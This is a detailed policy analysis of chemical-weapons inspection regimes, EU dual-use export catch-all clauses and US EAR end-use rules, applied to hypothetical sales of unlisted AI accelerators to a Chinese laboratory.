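At the 2024 rate, the average OCPF would wait about 32 years between inspections. The number of OCPF inspections fell slightly in 2025, when the OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries, 130 of them OCPFs.

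The agency carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 the Director-General warned that it might not complete the 2026 plan because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

Inspectors carried out 200 inspections across all types of industrial site in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", meaning unresolved questions about compliance. They found issues that needed further attention in 11 inspections and recommended that the declaration include more information in 108. They took and analysed samples in only six. Because of errors in declarations, three OCPF inspections took teams to sites that were not subject to inspection.

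Most governments keep their lists up to date, though some file late. In 2024, 26 of the 102 countries that submitted annual declarations of past activities missed the deadline, but updates covered 99.5 per cent of declarable other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

The accuracy of declarations from other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) is harder to judge. For trade in listed chemicals, the OPCW can compare the exporting country's figure with the importing country's. In 2024 it had 807 transfers above the declaration threshold to check, and it found discrepancies in 567. Governments don't declare trade in the unlisted chemicals that OCPFs make, so the OPCW can't run the same check on those sites and has to rely mainly on visits to find errors in their declarations.

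### Are the inspections worth their cost?

OCPF inspections took 1,141 of the 2,223 inspector-days that the OPCW spent on industry in 2024, slightly more than half. Many developing countries have long argued, through the Non-Aligned Movement, that inspections should follow a hierarchy of risk, with the most attention on known weapons ingredients and the least on unlisted chemicals. On this view, an inspector-day should be more useful at a Schedule 2 plant, which already handles chemicals that weapons makers want, than at a factory that makes paint solvents. Inspections also burden companies, whose staff have to prepare for the visit and escort the team.

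Supporters of OCPF inspections can reply that a government planning to hide production would avoid the plants that inspectors visit most. Schedule 2 sites are already inspected about once every five and a half years on average. Moving inspectors from OCPFs to Schedule 2 plants would make unlisted plants even safer places to hide production, and OCPFs make up almost 88 per cent of the sites open to inspection.

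The absence of uncertainties could mean that nobody was cheating, that the chance of a visit deterred people who would have cheated, or that inspectors missed something. The chance of detection appears to be modest. If every site had an equal chance of selection at the 2024 rate, a site making nerve agent would have a 27 per cent chance of being inspected at least once in ten years. Inspectors would still have to find the evidence within 24 hours, after the host government had at least five days to prepare. Returning to 241 inspections in 2027 would raise the annual share of OCPFs inspected only to about 3.5 per cent, if OCPFs received the same proportion of visits as in 2025.

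Critics also question which sites are chosen. A tonnage threshold selects for large producers, but a plant that makes one bulk chemical in fixed equipment is poorly suited to making nerve agent. A weapon maker would prefer smaller, corrosion-resistant reactors that can switch between products. Many makers of very potent drug ingredients have sealed equipment for handling dangerous substances but produce only kilograms a year, well below the declaration threshold. States discussed these ingredients and "OCPF site selection performance" in their 2024 consultations.

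Choosing inspection sites better might improve the regime more than a few dozen extra inspections. The annex already lets the Secretariat consider a site's characteristics, and governments could agree to declare whether equipment is adaptable. But companies would have to reveal more about their plants, and governments might see a higher risk score as an accusation. If selection followed a published formula too closely, a cheat could arrange a site to score low. Some randomness is worth keeping so that no declared site above the inspection threshold can count on avoiding inspection.

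The UK government also defends the system as a way to build trust between the treaty's members. Its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, delivered in November 2025, called industry verification a cornerstone of the treaty and welcomed the planned return to 241 inspections. Trust is hard to measure, but countries have reason to value a rule that applies to their rivals' factories as well as their own. In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called for a stronger, updated verification mechanism, including through the treaty's 2028 review conference.

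There is better evidence for the declarations than for the inspections. With fairly little administrative effort, the OPCW gets a nearly complete annual update of the addresses and approximate output of more than 4,600 declared sites. Inspections correct some of the entries and give companies a reason to take the declarations seriously, but they are much less effective at catching a determined weapons maker.

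### What the regime can do without, and what it depends on

The OPCW can inspect an OCPF without suspecting a violation. If one member does suspect another, the treaty lets it demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. No state had requested one by the end of 2024, partly because a request is a public accusation. Routine inspections involve no accusation, so the OPCW can do 200 a year.

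The Convention's duty to declare other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) applies even when the customer is unknown. Imhausen's suppliers often sold equipment for Libya's Rabta plant to brokers without knowing who would use it. The OCPF duty falls on the site that makes the chemicals, so intermediaries make no difference. The duty also applies without a sale. A company that makes 300 tonnes of an organic chemical and uses all of it in the next building must still declare, although it has exported nothing and an export control would never apply.

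The regime depends on a treaty and on national laws that implement it. Nearly every country has joined the Convention, but the OPCW can't require declarations from the few that haven't, which include North Korea and Egypt. An EU or US export clause can take effect without the consent of the buyer's country.

The Convention's coverage of unlisted plants relies on a quantity that companies can measure and inspectors can check. Chemical companies already record the tonnes they produce for their own accounts, and inspectors can compare the declared figure with deliveries, storage tanks and sales records. Tonnage doesn't depend on what the owner plans to do with the product, but it is only a rough guide to danger. An AI version would need a similar measure, such as the computing power installed in a data centre.

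Finally, inspectors need access to the sites. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons programme, which is more demanding than declaring OCPFs. It later amended that declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six warfare agents. In March 2026 the OPCW still had 19 unresolved questions, and more than 100 locations may have been connected with the programme.

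The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 made cooperation easier, but access could still come too late. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the visit until January 2026, when Syrian officials told the team that the cylinders were gone and that they didn't know where to find them. The next day the Syrian authorities said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard.

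## The EU clause on unlisted dual-use items

EU export law covers unlisted goods with an end-use catch-all, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on routine declarations. The current law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, applies directly in all 27 member states and replaced a 2009 regulation. Article 3 requires a licence (an "authorisation" in the regulation) to export anything on the EU's common control list, Annex I. Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 extend the requirement to some unlisted goods.

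### The uses that Article 4 names

Article 4 covers unlisted dual-use items meant for any of these uses:

- Weapons of mass destruction. This means use "in connection with" almost any work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, from development to storage and detection, or with developing, producing, maintaining or storing missiles that can deliver them. The destination makes no difference.
- A military end use, if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo.
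- Parts for military goods that someone exported from an EU country without a licence or in breach of one.

The words "in connection with" make the weapons category broad. It covers a computer that simulates warheads for a nuclear weapons institute, even though the computer will not be part of a warhead.

The military category is much narrower, because the regulation limits "military end-use" to three activities. The first is building the goods into items on a national military list. The second is using production, test or analytical equipment, or components for that equipment, to develop, make or maintain such items. The third is using unfinished products in a plant that makes such items. Metal castings for a tank factory meet this definition, but office computers for an army's payroll department don't, because the definition depends on how the goods are used and not on who owns them.

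For all three categories it is enough that the buyer intends part of the shipment for the named use.

### Informed, aware or suspicious

Article 4 keeps the three tiers of the 1994 regulation, with some important differences in wording. Under Article 4(1), the authority need only notify the exporter that the goods "are or may be intended" for one of the named uses. The authority may have learned of that possible use from intelligence that the exporter will never see.

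Article 4(2) requires exporters to notify the authority if they are themselves aware that their goods "are intended" for such a use. It omits the words "or may be", so a merely possible use doesn't trigger this duty. The article sets no deadline for the authority to decide whether to require a licence, and doesn't expressly tell the exporter to hold the goods in the meantime. It also doesn't define "aware", which leaves the term's practical meaning largely to official guidance.

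Article 4(3) lets member states set a lower threshold in national law, requiring a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that the goods are or may be meant for one of the uses the article names. The 1994 regulation let them require only a report in that situation.

The grounds for refusing a licence are much wider than the grounds for requiring one. Once an exporter has to apply, Article 15 requires the authority to weigh all relevant considerations, including foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion.

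### Is China under an arms embargo?

The military category matters for chip sales to China only if China counts as an embargoed country. The European Council, where the member states' leaders meet, agreed on an arms embargo in Madrid in June 1989, after the Chinese government crushed protests in Beijing. *Testimony of Richard F. Grimmett*, given to the US Senate, describes the embargo's whole text as a rather brief political declaration. *China*, by the Belgian peace research institute GRIP, reports that the member states have never agreed on the embargo's content and scope, and that each interprets it for itself.

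Article 2(19) of the regulation recognises only three kinds of arms embargo: those imposed by a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, by a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. Read literally, this definition excludes a declaration by the leaders.

Dutch practice also suggests that China is not under an arms embargo as article 2(19) defines the term. A Dutch general licence for information-security products excludes countries under an arms embargo "according to article 2(19)", and then excludes a list of named countries that includes China. Naming China would have been unnecessary if it already counted as embargoed, although a cautious drafter might cover the same country twice. A government that wanted to apply the military category to China would probably have to defend a looser reading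 of the definition in court.

### A catch-all for surveillance technology

Article 5 is the closest existing model for a clause about AI, because lawmakers wrote it for one technology and one kind of harm. It covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The preamble's examples are tools for breaking into systems and for deep packet inspection (reading the contents of network traffic), and it generally excludes products for billing, marketing or network security.

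The named uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law. The clause applies to sales to any country outside the EU, whether or not it is under an embargo. The triggers resemble those in Article 4, except that the exporter must be aware "according to its due diligence findings", which implies that the exporter has made some checks. As under Article 4, states may add a suspicion rule.

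Article 5 also has a procedure for turning one state's decision into a common rule. A state that requires a licence normally tells the others, which have 30 working days to review the information. If all the member states agree that essentially identical sales should need a licence, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations. Any one state can therefore block an addition to this small shared list.

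The surveillance controls in the 2021 law were a compromise. According to Michel, Caponetti and colleagues (2020), in *The European Union Dual-Use Items Control Regime*, the Commission proposed new surveillance controls in September 2016, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected several parts of them in 2019. It objected to the definition of the technology, to an EU list independent of the international regimes, and to explicit references to human rights. The 2021 law defines the technology and mentions human rights, but the common list of surveillance items requires unanimity.

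### Technical help and national lists

Article 8 covers technical assistance, such as repairs, training or advice, including by telephone or online. A provider needs a licence if the authority informs it that the items it is helping with may be meant for an Article 4 use, and must notify the authority if it is aware of such a use. These EU-wide duties apply only to help with listed items. States can extend the licence requirement to unlisted items, and can require a licence when the provider has grounds to suspect an Article 4 use.

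Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, even when the items are not intended for any of the uses in Article 4. Some governments have used this power to publish their own technical lists. The Netherlands controls advanced chip-making equipment, and France controls quantum computers and some equipment for making advanced electronics. Italy requires a licence to export piston engines usable in aircraft or drones, and their parts, to Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan, whatever the exporter knows about the customer.

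Article 10 lets other states use such controls, which SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls "transmissible controls" in its 2024 yearbook. If the Commission has published one state's national list, an authority elsewhere in the EU can inform one of its exporters that an item on that list may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights, and the exporter then needs a licence. Article 10 has no awareness trigger, so an exporter has no duty under it unless an authority informs it.

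### How unevenly the states apply the options

The European Commission's May 2026 note *Information on measures adopted by Member States* records which states have used each option. The table counts Belgium's partial measures as a yes.

| Option | States using it | Some of the states not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4(3): licence on suspicion of a weapons or military use | 16 | Germany, France, Netherlands, Spain, Poland |
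| Article 5(3): licence on suspicion, for surveillance items | 10 | Germany, France, Netherlands, Austria, Finland |
| Article 8(4): technical assistance for unlisted items, after a notice | 7 | Germany, France, Spain, Finland |
| Article 8(5): technical assistance, on suspicion | 6 | Germany, France, Netherlands, Finland |
| Article 9: national controls on unlisted items | 19 | Belgium, Poland, Greece, Croatia |

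More states have adopted suspicion rules over time. WorldECR's *EU charts Member State implementation of new dual-use regulation measures* (2022) named seven states that the note's edition of that year listed as using Article 4(3). These included the Netherlands, which the 2026 edition lists as not using it. Ten states now have suspicion rules for surveillance items, up from the five that an earlier edition listed, according to the National Law Review. Still, Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, have adopted neither rule.

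The differences matter because an exporter normally deals with the authority of the country where it is established. For example, a Danish company that suspects a customer wants its pumps for a missile factory needs a licence. A German company with the same suspicion can ship unless it is aware of the purpose or the authority has told it to apply for a licence.

States share information to limit this problem, but the duties are weak. A state that requires a licence for an unlisted item must normally tell the others, and they must give the information "due consideration". A state that receives a licence application for a sale essentially identical to one already refused elsewhere must consult the state that refused it, but can still approve the sale if it explains why. If a state never requires a licence, it has no application to check against the earlier refusal.

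### A sale of unlisted accelerators to China

The EU only recently began controlling AI chips by name. New entries took effect on 15 November 2025, and AFM's *Productos doble uso. Entrada en vigor del nuevo Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2025/2003* (2025), a notice from a Spanish machine-tool makers' association, lists them. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers certain integrated circuits, and 4A507 covers computers that contain one or more of them. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the additions as including advanced computing circuits.

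The international regimes could not agree unanimously on some of the newly listed items, according to the University of Liège (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) therefore relies on the member states, all of which told the Commission in May 2025 that they had accepted commitments to control additional items. The list's older measure of computer performance, "adjusted peak performance", counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so it misses most of the work an AI accelerator does.

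Suppose a distributor in Germany sells 5,000 accelerators to a commercial AI laboratory in Shanghai. Each chip has a TPP of 1,500 and is assumed here to fall outside the new entries. Together the chips have 7.5 million TPP, about as much as 470 Nvidia H100s. At their theoretical peak, they would take about 80 days to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations estimated for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. The laboratory tells the distributor that it will train a large language model and sell access to it.

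Article 3 doesn't apply because the chips are unlisted. Entry 4A507 doesn't cover servers that contain only unlisted chips.

Training a language model is not one of the weapons uses in Article 4(1)(a). The finished model might help somebody design a pathogen, but the article depends on what the buyer intends the chips for, and the laboratory doesn't intend that. Because a partial use is enough, the article would apply if the laboratory had also promised some computing time to a missile institute and the distributor or the German authority knew about the promise before the chips left.

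The military category in Article 4(1)(b) is a poor fit even if Germany treats China as embargoed. Putting the chips into drones would be a military end use, but it is less clear whether using them to train a model that selects targets would be. The EU's common military list includes some software, so an authority could argue that the cluster is production equipment for a military item, but that definition is easier to apply to machine tools and test benches than to a data centre. The category for spare parts in Article 4(1)(c) is irrelevant.

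The table shows how the result changes with the evidence about the purpose.

| What the evidence shows the chips are for | Result under Articles 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Training a commercial language model | No duty |
| Simulating warheads for a nuclear weapons institute | Article 4 applies, whatever the country |
| Installation in military drones | Article 4 applies if Germany treats China as embargoed |
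| Payroll work for an army | No duty, because this is not a "military end-use" |
| Sifting intercepted messages to find dissidents | No duty, because the chips are not specially designed for covert surveillance |

Where Article 4 applies, the distributor must notify the authority if it is aware of the purpose, and needs a licence if the authority tells it so. If the distributor learns only that a missile manufacturer owns a tenth of the laboratory, that might be grounds for suspicion in Sweden or Finland, and it would then need a licence. In Germany that fact alone creates no obligation, although the authority could send a notice if it learned of the ownership.

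The distributor's engineers can also help the laboratory install and tune the cluster without a licence. Germany hasn't extended Article 8 to unlisted items. If the chips go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Shanghai, the distributor is a broker and not an exporter, and the EU-wide brokering rule covers only listed items. Fifteen states have taken up the option to extend that rule, and Germany isn't one of them. (Whether renting out the chips from a German data centre would be an export at all is a separate question.)

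Germany's own control list, which adds to the EU's, covers cryogenic chips, quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, but not AI accelerators. The government could still stop the sale under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which lets it restrict an individual transaction to avert a danger to interests such as Germany's essential security or its foreign relations. Officials wouldn't need to show a weapons purpose, but they would need to learn of the sale in time, and section 6 doesn't require the distributor to tell them.

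An exporter in Luxembourg that knows or suspects that unlisted goods are likely to affect national or foreign security or human rights must inform the ministers, who tell it whether to apply for a licence. Finland's government can require a licence for a use that significantly endangers public or national security. Lithuania bans the export of all electronic integrated circuits and computers through its road crossings with non-EU countries, whatever their performance or purpose. A truck carrying the 5,000 accelerators couldn't cross into Belarus, but the ban wouldn't stop them from leaving by air.

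### What an AI clause modelled on Article 5 would have to define

Drafters would first have to describe the goods. Article 5 is narrow because it covers only "specially designed" items, and a company that sells interception software knows what it designed the software to do. No similar test would work for general-purpose accelerators. A clause could instead apply when the total TPP sold to one customer in a year exceeds a threshold, which would catch the 5,000-chip order and leave out a university that buys forty chips. But the laboratory could then split its order among several distributors, none of which would see the total.

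The named use could be an activity, such as a training run above a fixed number of operations. An exporter could compare the size of the order with that figure and question the customer. But this would require licences for ordinary commercial work, and the figure would become outdated like any other fixed compute threshold.

The alternative is to name a harm, as Article 5 does with repression. An exporter of surveillance equipment can often read about a police force's conduct before selling to it, but a model's harmful uses may only become apparent after training, when the laboratory already has the chips. Such a clause would therefore have to specify whether a later change of use matters, and whether a seller that still supplies software updates or repairs must report it.

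Article 5 applies worldwide, and a training clause with the same reach would cover laboratories in Toronto as well as Shanghai. Drafters could exempt a short list of partner countries, as Article 8 does for technical assistance. If they instead limited the clause to embargoed countries, they would have to decide whether China counts as embargoed.

Such a clause would also take time to adopt. The Commission can update Annex I by itself, but only to reflect international commitments that member states or the EU have accepted. A new article needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and the current regulation took from September 2016 to May 2021 to pass.

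A single member state could act sooner under Article 9 by listing accelerators above a lower performance level than the one in Annex I. Once the Commission had published that list, authorities in other member states could use Article 10 to require licences from their own exporters through individual notices. Each notice would have to concern a possible threat to public security or human rights, but the authority wouldn't have to find a weapons purpose. An authority that saw no such threat in a commercial language model could choose not to send a notice.

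## US end-use rules and unlisted chips

Part 744 of the EAR is the American counterpart of Articles 4 and 5. Each clause applies to a group of goods intended for a particular use, such as missile development, or a particular kind of user, such as a military intelligence service. One clause, which has no EU equivalent, can require a licence for unlisted chips because of the size of the computer they will go into, regardless of how the owner plans to use it.

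### The clauses of Part 744

With one exception, the clauses cover only items "subject to the EAR", meaning goods, software and technology within BIS's jurisdiction. These include everything in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. They also include foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American parts or whose makers relied on certain American technology.

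An exporter needs a licence if it knows of the use or if BIS has sent it a notice. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of the use. BIS can send notices under every clause in the table, so the trigger column gives only what the exporter must know.

| Clause | Does it reach every item subject to the EAR? | Countries | What the exporter must know | Review of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
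| § 744.2, nuclear | Yes | All except close partners such as Australia and Belgium | The item will be used, directly or indirectly, in nuclear explosive work or certain fuel and reactor work | Weighs factors such as the item's nuclear significance and the buyer's record |
| § 744.3, missiles | Yes | Group D:4 (missile concerns, including China) for long-range missiles and drones; almost worldwide for delivering weapons of mass destruction | The item will be used for them | Case by case; refusal if the item would make a material contribution |
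| § 744.4, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Worldwide | The item will be used for them | Case by case; refusal if the item would make a material contribution |
| § 744.6, support by US persons | Yes, and it also reaches items that are not subject to the EAR | Depends on the use: worldwide for chemical and biological weapons, a list including China for military intelligence, Group D:5 and Macau for advanced chipmaking | The support may assist the use | Refusal for a material contribution to weapons; presumption of denial for military intelligence and most chipmaking |
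| § 744.21, military | Only for Russia and Belarus; otherwise only items in a supplement | China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua, Venezuela; Russia, Belarus | The item is intended, wholly or partly, for a military use or user | Presumption of denial; policy of denial for Russia and Belarus, except food and medicine |
| § 744.22, military intelligence | Yes | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and states such as Iran and North Korea | The item is intended, wholly or partly, for a military intelligence use or user | Presumption of denial |
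| § 744.23(a)(1), supercomputers | No, only named categories of chips and computers | Group D:5 and Macau | The item is for a supercomputer there | Presumption of denial, with exceptions |
| § 744.23(a)(2), advanced chip factories | Yes, if the exporter knows that the factory makes advanced chips; otherwise only listed equipment, materials, software and technology | Group D:5 and Macau | The item will be used to develop or produce chips there | Presumption of denial, with exceptions |
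| § 744.23(a)(4), chipmaking equipment | No, only items on the Commerce Control List | Group D:5 and Macau, or companies based there | The item is for developing or producing such equipment | Presumption of denial, with exceptions |

Two other provisions, § 744.23(a)(3) and the new § 744.24 on rented compute, concern Chinese companies' use of AI chips outside China. Both cover only listed chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), § 744.24 covers the items in 3A090, except memory sold separately, and the matching computers, software and technology.

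The weapons clauses cover the widest range of goods. Under the nuclear clause, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), even an ordinary laptop needs a licence if the seller knows that a weapons laboratory will use it to design a bomb. BIS also requires exporters to halt a shipment already in transit if they receive a notice under one of several clauses, including those on weapons and military use.

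BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers every item going to the Russian armed forces but, for China, only items listed in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*. That list includes 3A991, a lower-tier category for chips that fall short of the stricter entries, so the China rule still covers unlisted AI chips.

The clause covers more of what an army does than Article 4 of the EU regulation. It applies to military users as well as military uses, so army payroll computers, which the EU definition leaves out, need a licence if they fall in one of the supplement's categories, as most do. Its definition of military use also includes anything that "supports or contributes to" the development or operation of military items. Chips for training a target-selection model would fit that wording much more easily than the EU's.

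In July 2024 BIS proposed extending the military clause to every item subject to the EAR for China and other countries under US arms embargoes (*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, 2024). BIS had not adopted the change by September 2026, when its overview of Part 744 still limited the clause for China to items in the supplement.

### The Entity List names buyers

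The clauses in the table require the exporter to work out what its customer is doing. The Entity List, also in Part 744, removes that work by naming customers. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury decide who goes on it. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Each entry that BIS publishes gives a name and address, the items that need a licence, and how BIS will review applications.

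In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of language models, to the Entity List and required a licence for every item subject to the EAR. An American firm therefore needs a licence to sell Zhipu even a low-powered chip or a desktop computer, whatever Zhipu plans to do with it. BIS also used the list to restrict supercomputers long before it wrote a clause about them. In 2015 it added China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres because it believed their machines supported nuclear explosive work.

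An exporter can check a name in seconds, and the government doesn't have to prove what happened to a particular shipment. But officials have to identify the company first, so the list won't include a new company with no record or an unrelated trader who resells the goods. The end-use clauses still apply to sales to such buyers, but only if the exporter knows enough.

### The supercomputer clause

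BIS created the supercomputer clause in October 2022, in the same rule that first controlled AI chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the new controls by citing China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. Supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. The clause applies if an exporter knows that the goods are for a sufficiently powerful computer in China, Macau or another Group D:5 country, even without evidence that the computer will be used for such simulations.

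The supercomputer clause in BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers chips in six categories and computers, electronic assemblies and components in six, with some overlap between the two sets. The categories include 3A991 for chips and 4A994 for computers, and items in either can otherwise go to an ordinary civilian buyer in China without a licence. Unlisted AI chips come under the clause because they have one of these lesser classifications. The clause does not cover software or goods with no classification of their own, such as most server racks and cables. However, BIS can require a licence by notice for any item subject to the EAR if it sees an unacceptable risk of use in a supercomputer.

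The clause covers developing, producing, installing, operating, maintaining and repairing a supercomputer, and making components for one. The threshold applies to the finished machine, so an exporter needs a licence to sell even one replacement processor for a machine that meets the definition. None of the EAR's licence exceptions applies.

By default, BIS presumes denial of a licence application for a Chinese buyer. It presumes approval if the end user is headquartered in the United States or a close partner country and no Chinese or other Group D:5 company owns a majority of it. It reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product that needs no licence under the section performs the same function. An American seller of AI chips could therefore argue that its Chinese customer can already buy an equivalent chip in China.

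#### The numerical line

BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, current to August 2026, defines a supercomputer as a system with a collective maximum theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 petaflops in single precision, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second on numbers with a fractional part. Double precision uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, and single precision uses 32-bit numbers.

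The volume corresponds to 400 racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high, on 6,400 square feet of floor. It may include empty space between racks and extend to adjacent floors.

Nvidia's specifications list the H100's peak speed as 67 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) in both double and single precision. The double-precision figure is for the chip's specialised matrix units, while its general-purpose units reach only 34 teraflops. The definition uses the maximum theoretical speed, so the higher figure seems right, and reaching 100,000 teraflops would take 1,493 chips. At the lower figure, it would take 2,942.

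The H20 can do only about 1 teraflop in double precision, so reaching 100 petaflops would take about 100,000 chips. Its published single-precision speed is about 44 teraflops, so reaching 200 petaflops would take about 4,546. The H800 also has almost no double-precision capacity but kept the H100's full single-precision speed.

| Chip | Double precision (teraflops) | Single precision (teraflops) | Fewest chips that make a supercomputer | Aggregate TPP of those chips |
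|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 67 | 67 | 1,493 | 23.6 million |
| H800 | 1 | 67 | 2,986 | 47.3 million |
| H20 | 1 | 44 | 4,546 | 10.8 million |

The last column shows that the supercomputer definition fits AI poorly, because neither half of it measures the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic used in AI training. A cluster of H20s therefore meets the definition with less than a quarter of the aggregate TPP that a cluster of H800s needs. The 4,546 H20s required have the same total TPP as about 680 H100s.

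DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined single-precision speed of 137 petaflops. The supercomputer clause's single-precision threshold is 200 petaflops, so it would not have covered the cluster unless other machines in the same space added the remaining 63. A Chinese company can therefore train a model close to the best of its time on a cluster that the clause does not cover.

The threshold has also become much easier to reach. When BIS wrote it, fewer than ten machines on the TOP500 supercomputer ranking had a double-precision peak of 100 petaflops. Now 1,493 H100s, drawing about one megawatt in total, are enough. The rule becomes stricter over time because smaller, more ordinary clusters reach the threshold each year.

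An older clause in Part 744 has become outdated in the same way. Section 744.17 restricts sales of microprocessors for military use in countries including China, with a cut-off of five billion calculations a second. The processor in a cheap phone is many times faster.

#### Spreading out the racks

The definition sets a minimum computing power within a given volume, not for the installation as a whole. If a data centre puts four servers with eight H20s each in every rack, 4,546 chips fill 143 racks, a little over a third of the permitted volume, and the cluster is a supercomputer. If it puts only one server in each rack, the 400 racks that fit in that volume hold 3,200 chips with a combined speed of 141 petaflops, which is below the minimum. The operator could link ten such blocks for a single training run, and no volume of 41,600 cubic feet would contain a supercomputer.

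That would take more floor space and cabling, and longer links between chips can slow training. Chip designers could also cut a chip's single-precision speed, as Nvidia cut double precision on the H800 and H20, though some training steps still use 32-bit numbers. BIS could respond by applying the clause to a cluster's aggregate TPP, wherever its racks are. Its new rule on rented compute already counts TPP across linked data centres.

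#### How often BIS has used the clause

The only public use of the clause against AI chips concerned the H20. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell the H20 to China because of the risk that it would be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer there. This reason is almost identical to the wording of the notice power in § 744.23. Nvidia expected up to $5.5 billion in charges for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government began issuing licences for the chip in August 2025.

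The letter applied to a whole product line, so BIS didn't have to show that any particular Chinese cluster met the definition of a supercomputer. BIS had cited the risk of military use in an earlier letter to Nvidia, which stopped unlicensed sales of the A100 and H100 in August 2022. No published penalty appears to be based on selling chips for an AI cluster that counted as a supercomputer. BIS keeps most licence decisions confidential, so it may have refused some applications on this ground without the public knowing.

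### An American chip below the threshold

Suppose the commercial AI laboratory in Shanghai orders 5,000 chips with the H20's specifications from an American start-up that has received no notice from BIS, instead of 5,000 accelerators from a German distributor. The chips fall below every cut-off in 3A090, and exporting chips in their category, 3A991, to a civilian customer in China needs no licence.

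The weapons clauses don't cover training a language model for sale. They would apply if the start-up knew the laboratory would use the chips to design a pathogen for a weapon. In May 2025 BIS warned exporters that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The military clause would apply if the start-up knew part of the order was for the Chinese armed forces.

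The supercomputer clause could apply even without such evidence. The 5,000 chips have a combined single-precision speed of 220 petaflops. If the start-up knows that the laboratory will install them together in racks of ordinary density, it needs a licence, and BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial. The German distributor needed no licence to sell the same number of chips to the same customer.

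If the laboratory says that it will put 2,500 chips in Shanghai and 2,500 in another province, each site has 110 petaflops and the start-up can ship. If the laboratory later decided to move all the chips into one hall, it would itself need a licence, because the EAR treats a change in end use within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer". But if it moved them without a licence, the party breaking the law would be a company in China, where BIS cannot search premises or seize records. The start-up would have done nothing wrong if it had reasonably believed the original plan.

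None of these clauses would require a licence for an ordinary company's order of 2,000 chips for a new site. An order from Zhipu would need one because Zhipu is on the Entity List. For orders of this size, the US and EU rules give much the same result unless the government has already named the buyer or notified the seller.

### A Chinese design made abroad

If a Chinese company designs a chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it, no American company sells the chip, so BIS's jurisdiction depends on its foreign direct product rules. These rules can cover a foreign-made item if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory is a product of such technology. Almost every factory that makes advanced chips has American machines for steps such as depositing and etching thin layers, so the equipment condition is easy to meet.

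But each rule has a further condition, and these are the relevant ones:

- The advanced computing rule applies if the chip reaches the performance level of 3A090, with conditions on where it is going or who designed it.
- The Entity List rules apply if certain listed companies, such as Huawei, are involved in the transaction.
- The supercomputer rule applies if someone knows that the chip is for a supercomputer in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

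An unlisted chip from a little-known Chinese designer may meet none of the conditions that would make it subject to the EAR, even though it was made with American machines. In that case, the end-use rules in Part 744 can't apply to it.

The presumption that advanced logic chips are listed makes that outcome harder to reach, and the November 2026 rule added a further obstacle for designers without BIS's approval or authorisation. Holland & Knight explain that factories and packaging companies need a licence to transfer these designers' advanced chips anywhere in the world, and that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and a group of partner countries can't qualify as authorised. China isn't in that group, so a Chinese company with a genuinely low-powered chip may struggle to find a foreign factory willing to make it.

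BIS has also tried to control Chinese chips after production. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found silicon made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. SMIC, a manufacturer that uses American equipment, has also made Ascend chips for Huawei in China.

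On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Chinese chips that meet the 3A090 performance level and named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as likely examples. It reasoned that their makers had probably used American software, technology or equipment. If so, the designer would have needed a licence to send its production technology to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to hand over the finished chips. BIS had no reason to think that either had a licence, so it warned that the chips probably resulted from an export violation.

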